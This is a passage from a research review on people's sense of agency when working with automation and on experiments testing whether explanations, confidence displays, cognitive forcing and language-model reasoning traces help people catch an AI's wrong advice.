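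Researchers use intentional binding to measure the feeling of control without asking people about it. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and colleagues asked people to press a key that produced a tone. People perceived the press as later, and the tone as earlier, than when either happened alone. When a magnetic pulse to the brain caused the movement, the movement and the tone seemed further apart. In the original method, participants report the position of a clock hand at each event. In a quicker version, they estimate the interval between the events. For example, if someone judges a 750-millisecond delay to be 650 milliseconds when they chose to press the key, but 750 when the movement was involuntary, they show 100 milliseconds of binding (the numbers are invented).

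Nobody mentions control during the task, so participants can't easily shape their answers to suit the experimenter. But researchers disagree about what the estimates measure. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* (2024) cites an experiment in which binding disappeared once people believed that their action had not caused the effect. A belief about causes may therefore be enough to produce binding. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* (2022) cites studies that found comparable binding without any intended action. If these critics are right, binding shows that a person links two events as cause and effect, but not that they feel they caused either.

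Binding and ratings often disagree as well. In *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* (2024), people who showed more binding did not score significantly higher on a questionnaire about their sense of agency. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* (2026) defends both measures, arguing that binding may capture an unreflective link between action and outcome, and ratings a considered judgement about who did what. That is reasonable, but it means a change in one measure is not evidence of a change in the other. Binding may also be a poorer measure when people work with machines. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) reports that binding reflected the sense of agency when two people acted together, but not when a person acted with a computer.

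### Automation in a flight simulator

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used these measures in a flight simulator instead of the key-and-tone experiment. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, with no particular expertise in flying, supervised an aircraft on a set path. When another aircraft got in the way, the system marked it with a red circle. The participant or the system then had to choose a new heading, enter it and press a button to engage it. The researchers varied how much of this the participant did.

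| Condition | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | System | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and entry | System | System | Person |
| Full automation | System | System | System |

A message showing whether the manoeuvre had worked appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after engagement, and participants estimated the delay. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre.

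With every step up in automation, the delay seemed longer and the ratings fell. The effects were large. Partial eta squared, the share of variation that goes with a factor once the other factors in the design are set aside, was 0.69 for the time estimates and 0.79 for the ratings. (Each person served in all four conditions, which tends to produce higher values than comparing separate groups, and 13 people is a small sample.)

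In three of the four conditions, participants pressed the same button and waited for the same message, so the difference in their estimates of the delay must come from what they had done beforehand. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing and planning an action contribute to the feeling of controlling its result. They may be right, but someone who has just picked a heading and dialled it in has also been busier, and that alone might make a delay seem shorter. Under full automation there was no button to press, so participants timed the delay from a green light, which makes that condition harder to compare with the others. At the shortest delay, automation had no significant effect on the estimates.

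The team also found an average correlation of −0.84 between the two measures within each person. This is weaker support for binding than it looks, because each correlation rests on only four points, one per condition. Any two quantities that change steadily with automation would correlate strongly across four points, even if they were otherwise unrelated.

A separate team, Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes, also found a gradual loss of agency as automation increased, so the basic finding doesn't depend on one laboratory. They used three levels of automation and asked people to reproduce the interval between a key press and a tone. It is less clear that the loss needs a remedy. The falling ratings in the flight simulator were accurate, since participants who only watched had not caused the manoeuvre. A message that persuaded them that they had would have made their ratings less accurate.

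Automation can also make people feel more in control. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, asked people to steer a moving dot into a square with two keys. In one condition, the computer ignored their wrong key presses. When a delay in the dot's response made the game very hard, people felt more in control with this help than when the computer carried out every command. The dot went where they wanted, although they had less control over it. Pagliari and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which the effect persisted even after researchers told participants that the computer was responsible for their improvement.

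*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda et al., 2021) offers a way to reconcile these results. Participants felt more in control as automation went from low to medium, and their sense of control fell only when automation exceeded about 90%, even though performance was still improving. People apparently take credit for a machine's success as long as they contribute something to it.

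### Advance notice and confidence displays

If automation weakens the feeling of control partly because people can't tell what a machine will do, information about the machine might restore it. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018), in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, tested this in two experiments on aircraft supervision. Participants received messages about what the system was about to do. They accepted the system more readily and performed better with the messages. Pagliari and colleagues report that the messages also increased participants' sense of control.

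*The Influence of Sharing Intentions of Driving Assistance System*, by Okitsu, Wen and colleagues in Japan, reports a similar effect in cars. When the driver wanted one thing and the assistance system did another, spoken notice of the system's intention increased drivers' sense of agency and their trust in the system, and improved their driving. This result from another team is useful because Bruno Berberian, who led the flight-simulator study, also co-wrote much of the French work on this question.

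Vantrepotte and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions*, showed people how confident a system was in its own decision. Participants had to avoid an obstacle. On some trials they chose the direction freely, and on others the system imposed its choice. When the system displayed its confidence, participants had a stronger sense of agency, felt surer of the decision, performed better and rated the system as more acceptable. The team later planned a follow-up to detect a modest effect of 0.4 standard deviations.

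Two findings complicate this result. Participants who saw the system's confidence reported exerting less control in the task, even though they felt more in control. Their sense of agency was also stronger when the system made the decision for them, the opposite of the flight simulator result.

In the follow-up, *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) tested whether it matters how good the system is. Forty people did 432 trials each over two days, and the team analysed data from 34 people, excluding six whose time estimates barely followed the real delays. A cloud of dots drifted left or right among randomly moving ones, and participants pressed an arrow key to avoid it. On half the trials they chose the arrow themselves, and on the other half they had to press the one the system had selected. The system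 displayed its confidence half of the time, as a number up to 100. It came in three versions that were, on average, worse than the participants, as good as them or better. The team measured only binding this time, because people who have just said they feel in control might then rate the system more favourably.

Binding was strongest with the least reliable system. Participants underestimated the delay between their key press and a sound by 159 milliseconds with that system, 146 with the middle one and 127 with the most reliable one (partial eta squared 0.22). This pattern appeared only when the system displayed its confidence, with underestimates of 184 milliseconds for the least reliable system and 121 for the most reliable. Averaged over all three systems, the display made no significant difference to binding, although the paper's abstract reports a stronger sense of agency with the more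 explicable system. Without the display, binding was again stronger when the system imposed the choice (156 milliseconds) than when participants made it themselves (121).

Vantrepotte and colleagues had predicted the effect of reliability. They argue that people concentrate harder when their assistant is unreliable, and that the confidence display lets them know when to do so. This is plausible, but it would mean that binding in this task measures effort at least as much as felt control. Designing a system to maximise binding would favour an unreliable assistant with a confidence display.

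The result also fits badly with the idea that people accept a system because it makes them feel in control. Participants seem to have wanted a system that was right. Their ratings of usefulness rose as binding fell, from 45 out of 100 for the least reliable system to 55 and 67 for the more reliable ones.

When participants chose freely, they were right 82.2% of the time with the display and 78.8% without it. On hard trials, the display also made their agreement with choices the system imposed follow its reliability somewhat more closely. This is a step towards calibrated trust in the system as a whole, though not in particular answers. But the display significantly improved accuracy only with the most reliable system, and significantly increased satisfaction only with the least reliable one.

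Experiments on simulated self-driving cars have come closer to giving people reasons for what the car does. A car's proximal intention is roughly what it is about to do, such as change lanes, and its distal intention is the longer-term goal this serves, such as leaving at the next exit. *Sense of Agency in Human – AI Interaction* (Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues, 2023) found that people's implicit sense of agency was highest when the car explained both. In *Aligning Minds and Machines* (2026), automation significantly reduced people's ratings of control, and explanations partly restored them, especially when they covered both intentions.

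### Giving instructions to a computer

People increasingly tell a computer what they want and leave it to act, which falls somewhere between supervising a task and doing it themselves. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) studies this by adapting an experiment on pairs of people. In the original experiment, reported in *Action and perception in social contexts* (Pfister and colleagues, 2014), a leader pressed a button, which prompted a follower to press another. Leaders showed binding for the follower's response, but neither leaders nor followers showed it for the effect of that response.

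Didion's team replaced the follower with a computer. In their first experiment, 36 online participants pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then named a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. If participants pressed an arrow key, the voice repeated their choice. If they pressed the space bar, the computer picked a direction at random. Participants underestimated the interval between key press and beep, judged the one between beep and voice roughly correctly, and overestimated the one between voice and movement.

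Participants had little reason to care where the square went, so the second experiment, with 50 people, turned the task into a game. The square became a ghost that won or lost ten points depending on which way it moved, and the voice now followed the key press directly, without a beep. Participants underestimated the time between their key press and the voice by about 42 milliseconds. They overestimated the time between the voice and the ghost's movement by about 31 milliseconds, which was not significantly different from zero. The team concludes that people felt agency over the computer's first action but not over the final outcome.

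In both experiments, time estimates did not differ significantly between moves whose direction participants had chosen and moves they had left to chance. Their ratings of how much they had caused the ghost to move differed much more. These were mostly high when participants had picked the direction and low when they had pressed the space bar for a random move, even if that move had won them points. The ratings therefore accurately reflected whether participants had chosen the direction, but binding did not reflect this.

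The claim that people felt no agency over the outcome calls for caution. The interval that showed no binding began with the computer's voice, not with an action by the participant, and the team never asked people to estimate the whole time from key press to movement. The analysis also used the error that remained in each estimate after a statistical correction for the length of the interval. These remaining errors average about zero across all trials, so if one interval comes out short, another has to come out long. The experiments do show that the later interval seemed longer relative to the earlier one, and Didion and colleagues report that the uncorrected errors followed a similar pattern.

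The researchers argue that if people don't automatically feel they caused what a computer did on their instructions, designers should slow them down at the right moments and get them to think about their responsibility. The difference between the arrow keys and the space bar also suggests that how people instruct an AI agent could matter. Telling an agent to delete a particular email is like pressing an arrow key, but telling it to tidy up an inbox is closer to pressing the space bar, and the user may not think of a missing email as their own doing. The researchers warn, though, that results from a simple game may not carry over to personal agents or remote surgery.

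### Feeling in control without being in control

The best demonstration that people can feel control they do not have is a 2004 experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, which Didion and colleagues describe. Each participant wore a smock and kept their arms by their sides. An experimenter stood behind them and reached through the sleeves, so that the experimenter's arms appeared to be the participant's own. Participants had no control over these arms but reported some, particularly when they heard instructions that previewed each movement.

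Those previews are uncomfortably like the messages in the experiments by Le Goff and colleagues. In both cases, someone learns what is about to happen, it happens, and they feel more in control of it. The people supervising the aircraft also performed better, so their feeling of control was not simply a delusion. A person who knows what a machine will do next can prepare for it. The evidence that the messages helped is the improved performance, because a rise in felt control would have looked much the same if the messages had been useless.

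Other cues also produce a feeling of control. Gamblers place higher bets when they start the bet themselves, even though the odds are the same. In a study where people shared a task with a computer, participants judged that they had caused the outcome when the researchers told them they had.

Pagliari and colleagues think such illusions of control can be worth having if they keep operators involved, and they cite some evidence for this. People attend more closely to events they believe they control, and the brain responds less strongly to errors when the sense of agency is low. However, they also cite a driving study in which people held the wheel and watched the road after the car reminded them to, but still failed to stop it from hitting an object in its path.

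In the dot-cloud experiment, participants had no say in the direction when the system imposed its choice, whatever the display told them. Yet by the usual interpretation of binding, they felt at least as much agency on those trials as when they chose for themselves. The time estimates therefore don't measure how much control people actually had.

Most of these experiments also gave people advance notice of what a system would do, or a score for how confident it was, but not its reasons. The person with the headache might reasonably act on a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen if answers with the same confidence score had nearly always been right, but the score would give them nothing to check against the leaflet in the packet. The self-driving cars did give something like reasons, but *Aligning Minds and Machines* measured agency by a rating of felt control and by intentional binding. Neither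 measure shows whether hearing the car's reason helps a driver notice when the car is wrong.

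## Experiments with explanations of a model's predictions

To test whether explanations help people notice a system's mistakes, researchers have mostly used systems simpler than self-driving cars, such as programs that price flats, sort reviews or suggest diagnoses. The best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2023, and few of them involve a chatbot. They still provide some of the most direct evidence on two premises of the argument for human-centred AI: that explanations help people understand a system, and that people who understand a system trust it when they should.

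### The advice-taking design

In most of these experiments, a participant sees a case, such as a beer review or the details of a flat, along with a model's recommendation, and makes the final decision. The researchers randomly choose which participants also see an explanation, usually a list of how much each feature counted, highlighted words in a text, or a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the model. They also control how often the model is wrong, either by selecting the cases or by simulating the model. They can then compare the groups separately on cases where the model's advice is right and cases where it is wrong.

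If participants give a numerical answer before they see the model's, researchers can calculate the weight of advice. This measure comes from older research on how people take advice, and shows how far someone moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the person's final estimate. Someone who values a flat at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Whether a high weight is good depends on whether the model was right.

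Researchers also test whether a person and a model do better together than either does alone, a result they call complementary performance. This standard is demanding but reasonable, because if the model alone would have done better than the pair, involving the person made the decisions worse.

Some experiments give participants only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, reports a benefit, but its participants would have got every case right by accepting every recommendation, so the result can't show whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

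### Transparent models and flats with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in all. Participants estimated the prices of flats on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a model that multiplied either two or eight features of each flat by weights and added up the results. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only the prediction. The two-feature and eight-feature versions almost always made the same predictions, so differences between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

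In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better than the others at guessing its predictions. They evidently understood the model, but they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. They would have done better to follow it more closely, because it was more accurate than the participants on ordinary flats.

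The last flat, which the researchers had invented to exploit a weakness in the model, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so its predicted price was far too high. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected this prediction less than those who couldn't, even though the mistake was visible in the weights. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

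In the third experiment, a thousand new participants priced all 12 flats before they learned about the model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, people who saw the model's weights corrected its mistake about as well as those who didn't. Weight of advice also hardly differed between the simple visible model and the complex hidden one. It hardly changed either when the researchers attributed the predictions to a human expert.

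The researchers suspected that all the numbers in the earlier experiments had distracted people from the odd layout. Those participants had also guessed what the model would predict shortly before giving their final estimates, and the guess may have pulled those estimates towards it. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, the researchers dropped the guessing and warned half of the participants that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again corrected the model less if they could see its weights, but this difference essentially disappeared among those who were warned. That fits the idea that people had overlooked the layout, though a red message about an unusual flat would probably make people doubt almost any prediction.

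However, the weights were useful to the researchers, who could see that the model overvalued bathrooms and designed the last flat accordingly. Caruana's team also used visible weights to find the asthma problem in a model of pneumonia deaths. People who study a model to find its weaknesses can make much better use of its weights than someone pricing a dozen flats.

### Explanations and the acceptance of wrong advice

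By 2020, several studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the models in these studies were usually much more accurate than the participants. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the model 87% and the two together 75%. On a task like that, people can become more accurate just by agreeing with the model more often.

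Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They had 1,626 people judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answer questions from the American law-school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, which is complementary performance. Those who also saw the words that had most influenced the model reached 88%, which was not significantly different. The explanations added no significant benefit on the other two tasks either.

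The overall figures combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, an explanation of the model's choice improved people's accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong, much as the persuasive explanation did in the 100-answer example. On the book reviews, however, the same type of explanation improved accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found these reviews easy, so they noticed the model's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

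Better explanations did not solve the problem. More participants said explanations were useful when a member of the team, rather than the software, had picked out the key phrases (53% against 38% on the beer reviews), but their decisions were no more accurate. The team also tried showing evidence for both answers whenever the model was unsure. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because doubting one answer doesn't always help people find a better one. When the team analysed participants' comments, only about 5% mentioned using the explanation to check the model's reasoning.

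*Why not both?* (2025) reports a similar result from a later experiment, in which 112 people used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year. Seeing the model's confidence was enough to improve their accuracy, mainly when they were unsure and the model was confident. People who also saw how much each feature counted did better on a test of how the model worked. As with the flats, an explanation can evidently improve people's understanding of a model without improving their decisions, which is a problem for the premise that understanding leads to calibrated trust.

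If explanations raise acceptance partly just by being there, an empty explanation might raise it too. Social psychologists had found that people are more likely to agree to a request that comes with a reason, even if the reason contains no information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 30 people with a program that gave nutritional recommendations. One group got real explanations, one got none, and one got "placebic" explanations, which look like reasons but give no information (an invented example is "We recommend this meal because our algorithm selected it"). People reported similar trust with placebic and real explanations. But 30 people in three groups are too few to rule out a sizeable difference, and the result concerns reported trust, not whether people relied on the recommendations.

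Other experiments suggest that explanations persuade people less easily. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated the accuracy of an image classifier when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some of them saw explanations that sounded plausible but had little to do with how the AI had reached its prediction. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation. Participants tended to rely on their own intuition, which is probably harder to do in technical subjects such as drug interactions.

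### Clinicians advised by biased models

Many of these participants were online workers paid a few dollars, and professionals might do better in their own field. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomized study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. Malcom and Smith describe the study for general readers in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in the United States. They read about real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

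Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when the clinicians also saw a heat map of the chest X-ray.

The researchers also trained some models to be biased. One of them gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Advice from biased models reduced accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The heat maps might therefore have had no effect or prevented more than half of this loss, but the best estimate is that most of it remained.

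Only clinicians who could interpret the heat map could tell from it that something was wrong. A coloured patch over a rib shows which part of the image affected the prediction. The clinician still has to work out that the model is responding to thin bone, which is a sign of old age, and is treating old age as evidence of pneumonia. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. The US Food and Drug Administration had called on developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent so that clinicians could review it. This result suggests that heat maps are a poor way to do this.

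Heat maps have not clearly helped specialists either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a heat map was added to the prediction. The last increase was not significant, and practice could account for some of it because the heat maps came last. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

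### When people check and what they can verify

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh whether checking an AI's advice is worth the effort, whereas many researchers had blamed overreliance on cognitive biases. People can accept the advice, use the explanation to check it, or do the task themselves. If checking takes about as much work as doing the task, the explanation saves them no effort and many won't use it.

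Five studies with 731 people tested whether explanations reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Participants had to find the correct one of four exits from a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The AI explained its suggestion by highlighting a path to the exit, and when it was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. It reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50, which are tedious to solve by hand.

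The other studies mostly fit this account. When the path appeared in words ("left, up, right"), people overrelied about as much as they did with no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue wherever it had crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

Higher pay also reduced overreliance in a study where 114 people earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The AI was wrong on roughly one maze in four, so checking its answers was worth at most about a quarter of a cent per maze at the low rate and 12 cents at the high one. Skipping the check at the low rate would have been reasonable.

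Mazes suit explanations unusually well, though, because the path contains everything a person needs to check the answer. Whenever the AI was wrong, the mistake was visible in the path. A list of feature weights doesn't give people a comparable way to check a prediction.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the person and the AI together did not outperform whichever of them did better alone. In three others the pair outperformed both, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. In the remaining five, the pair outperformed both and, in Fok and Weld's judgement, the explanation made the answer easier to verify. These five included results from the mazes and from some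 experiments with language models. The results fit the theory, but they support it less strongly than they seem to, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results had been published.

Whether people can verify an answer often depends more on the question than on the type of explanation. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm is enough to verify the answer. If they ask whether a film review is positive, highlighted praise for the special effects is weak evidence, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Some predictions can't be verified when people have to act on them, even with an explanation. For example, a judge can't check whether a defendant will commit another crime next year.

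An explanation may still reveal an obvious mistake, such as a diagnosis of lung cancer based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this is rare, because models often make mistakes for plausible reasons. A bad reason also doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, and anyone who rejects the answer still has to solve the problem from scratch.

People who can verify a model's answers still need to know the subject. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who classify images with a model that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell when the model is right, and they give their own answer when it is wrong. Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone, would reach 82% accuracy (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), while Blake, who is right 50% of the time alone, would reach only 55%.

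The theory also implies that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. The highlighted path would be just as useful if the AI had guessed the exit and worked out the path afterwards. The person with the headache might learn more from the relevant line of the packet leaflet than from a perfectly accurate account of the chatbot's computation. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help developers find faults in a model and help users learn its strengths and weaknesses over time.

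The two accounts explain the maze results in the same way, and also why feature weights so often fail to help, but they imply different remedies. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, raising the stakes or making the AI's answers easier to check should reduce overreliance on many tasks. Fok and Weld doubt that any explanation can make answers easy to verify on most tasks, so they think a better explanation would often help little.

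The clinicians' results fit both accounts, because the heat maps were hard to interpret and did not verify the diagnosis. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues is more informative, because participants who judged reviews had a reason to check the model's answers. They earned a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying a model that was right 84% of the time. The explanations still didn't help them. This result slightly favours Fok and Weld's account, although a beer review is so quick to read that an explanation could not have saved much effort.

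### Making people think before they see the advice

If people skip explanations to save effort, designers can try to make them put in the effort. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed a method from medicine, where checklists and deliberate pauses are meant to interrupt snap diagnoses. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate.

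A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. It also suggested replacements and showed how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar its flavour was. Some participants saw this advice immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing.

When the AI identified the wrong ingredient, participants who saw the advice immediately followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With cognitive forcing, participants followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. Participants without AI were right about the same meals 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the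 study doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

Across all meals, people identified the right ingredient about equally often with cognitive forcing (57%) and without it (56%). Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the forcing designs also made people rely less on correct advice. So some of the apparent benefit may have come from people being more cautious about all advice, which is worthwhile only if wrong advice is common or has serious consequences.

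Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64) but did not find the task more difficult. On average they liked and trusted these designs slightly less, though the differences were not significant. But the more someone liked or trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. A company that chose the design its users preferred could easily end up with one that lets more mistakes through.

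People who enjoy mental effort also gained more from cognitive forcing on the harder part of the task. When the AI was wrong, they chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with cognitive forcing, up from 2%. For everyone else, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant increase. Both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the right ingredient.

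### Pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, with or without explanations of the AI's output. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). *AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses AI agents to find, read and add new studies as they appear. It estimates the shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). The intervals overlap, so the larger estimate doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI.

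The average combines tasks with opposite results. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people and AI improved performance when people alone were better than the AI, and reduced it when the AI was better. This may be because people who are good at a task are also good at spotting bad advice about it. If so, people may be least able to catch an AI's mistakes on tasks where it outperforms them.

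When a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two would alone, the AI may still have improved the person's decisions. In the study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the model, which was right 87% of the time by itself. Someone who would otherwise have to decide alone might welcome that help.

The averages also depend on how often researchers make the AI wrong. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, half of the cases with AI advice used a biased model, and advice without heat maps reduced clinicians' accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points on average. If only one case in ten had used a biased model, and clinicians had responded to each type of advice in the same way, their accuracy would have risen by about 1.5 points on average. A hospital would need separate figures for the effects of biased and unbiased advice, along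 with an estimate of how often its own system is biased.

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. This is reasonable evidence that explanations are associated with greater trust, but not that they make trust better calibrated.

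## Experiments with the visible reasoning of language models

The explanations in most of those experiments were feature weights, highlighted words or heat maps, which people had to interpret before they could use them. A language model can write an argument for its answer in ordinary prose. A reader might find the step where the argument goes wrong, and a reasoning trace might contain doubts and false starts that a polished answer leaves out. Several teams have tested whether reading such text helps people. They mostly study only how the text affects its readers and set aside faithfulness, meaning whether the text reports what really produced the answer.

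### Judging answers that people cannot check

Palod and colleagues compared five ways of presenting a model's answers to entrance-exam problems. The participants mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw either the full reasoning trace from DeepSeek R1, an open model that does not hide its traces, or a summary of that trace. The rest read arguments that a different model had written afterwards, either for the answer or both for and against it. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

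| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

People who saw the full reasoning trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. These rates don't support the conclusion in the team's abstract that traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments for and against help people tell the two apart. By d′, calculated here from the acceptance rates, people told right answers from wrong ones about as well with the full trace as with the arguments for and against. False trust,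 the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest with the answer alone (47.3%) and lower with the trace (41.9%), although the paper's introduction states that traces increased it.

Judgement accuracy rose from 53.8% with the answer alone to 60.4% with either the full trace or the arguments for and against. Half of the answers were wrong, so accuracy is the average of the share of right answers people accepted and the share of wrong answers they rejected. The team also reports that people accepted 60.9% of right answers with the answer alone, 76.0% with the trace and 67.7% with the arguments for and against, figures slightly different from those above. People must therefore have rejected about 47%, 45% and 53% of wrong answers, respectively. The trace improved accuracy only because people accepted more right answers, while the arguments for and against improved both rates a little.

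The groups were so small that each rate could be off by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Seeing the trace probably did lead people to accept more right answers, but the drop in wrong answers accepted when people saw arguments for and against could easily be due to chance.

The benefit also depended on what people already knew. Among participants who said they knew the solution at once, those who saw only the model's answer judged it correctly 80% of the time. Among participants who said they could not solve the problem, those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 46.7% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Accuracy in this second group was 58.9% with the trace, 57.0% with the summary and 56.7% with the arguments for and against. These subgroups are small, but the results suggest that visible reasoning may help most when people cannot solve the problem themselves.

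Participants said the trace helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 56.5% of cases. They said the same of the argument for the answer in 83% of cases, even though the argument was written by a different model that had no part in producing the answer. Participants accepted the answer 87% of the time when they called the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they called it unhelpful, but they judged correctly more often when they called it unhelpful (67% versus 56%). Participants may have taken a muddled trace as a sign that the model was struggling. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so they may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

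### Arguments for and against an answer

Readers of a one-sided argument don't learn what someone who disagreed would say. Palod and colleagues compare their two-sided format to peer review, in which referees list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and an editor weighs them. For the question about ibuprofen, the case for might be that a dose or two rarely causes problems, and the case against might be that ibuprofen can make some blood pressure tablets less effective and strain the kidneys. Even a reader who couldn't weigh the two would have something specific to look up in the leaflet or ask a pharmacist about.

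A language model can also write a fluent case against a right answer, and *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that model-written rationales sway people's sense of what is plausible. If the cases for and against an answer were equally persuasive whether or not it was right, seeing both would only make people more doubtful. This may have happened in a study by Bansal and colleagues, where people shown evidence for both answers agreed with the model less but did not become significantly more accurate. Palod's participants, however, did not just become more doubtful, because they accepted more right answers with the two-sided format than with the answer alone.

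Doubt can still make people's judgements worse. Among people who said they knew the solution at once, those who read both sides judged correctly 61.5% of the time, well below the 80% for those who saw only the answer. This comparison rests on too few cases to prove that the counterarguments led anyone to abandon a correct judgement, but it would not be surprising if they did.

The value of showing arguments for and against an answer also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose it were right 95% of the time and people still accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in the table. They would judge about 74% of answers correctly with the full trace and 67% with the arguments for and against, because rejecting a right answer would be by far the most common mistake. If they accepted every answer, they would be correct 95% of the time. Two-sided arguments are therefore most useful where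 wrong answers are common, or where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, such as when rejecting a right answer only leads to a few minutes on an unnecessary call to a pharmacist.

### Knowing something the model does not

People may also know a relevant fact that the model lacks. For example, someone who asks about ibuprofen may have kidney trouble they haven't mentioned. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use such knowledge after reading a model's reasoning.

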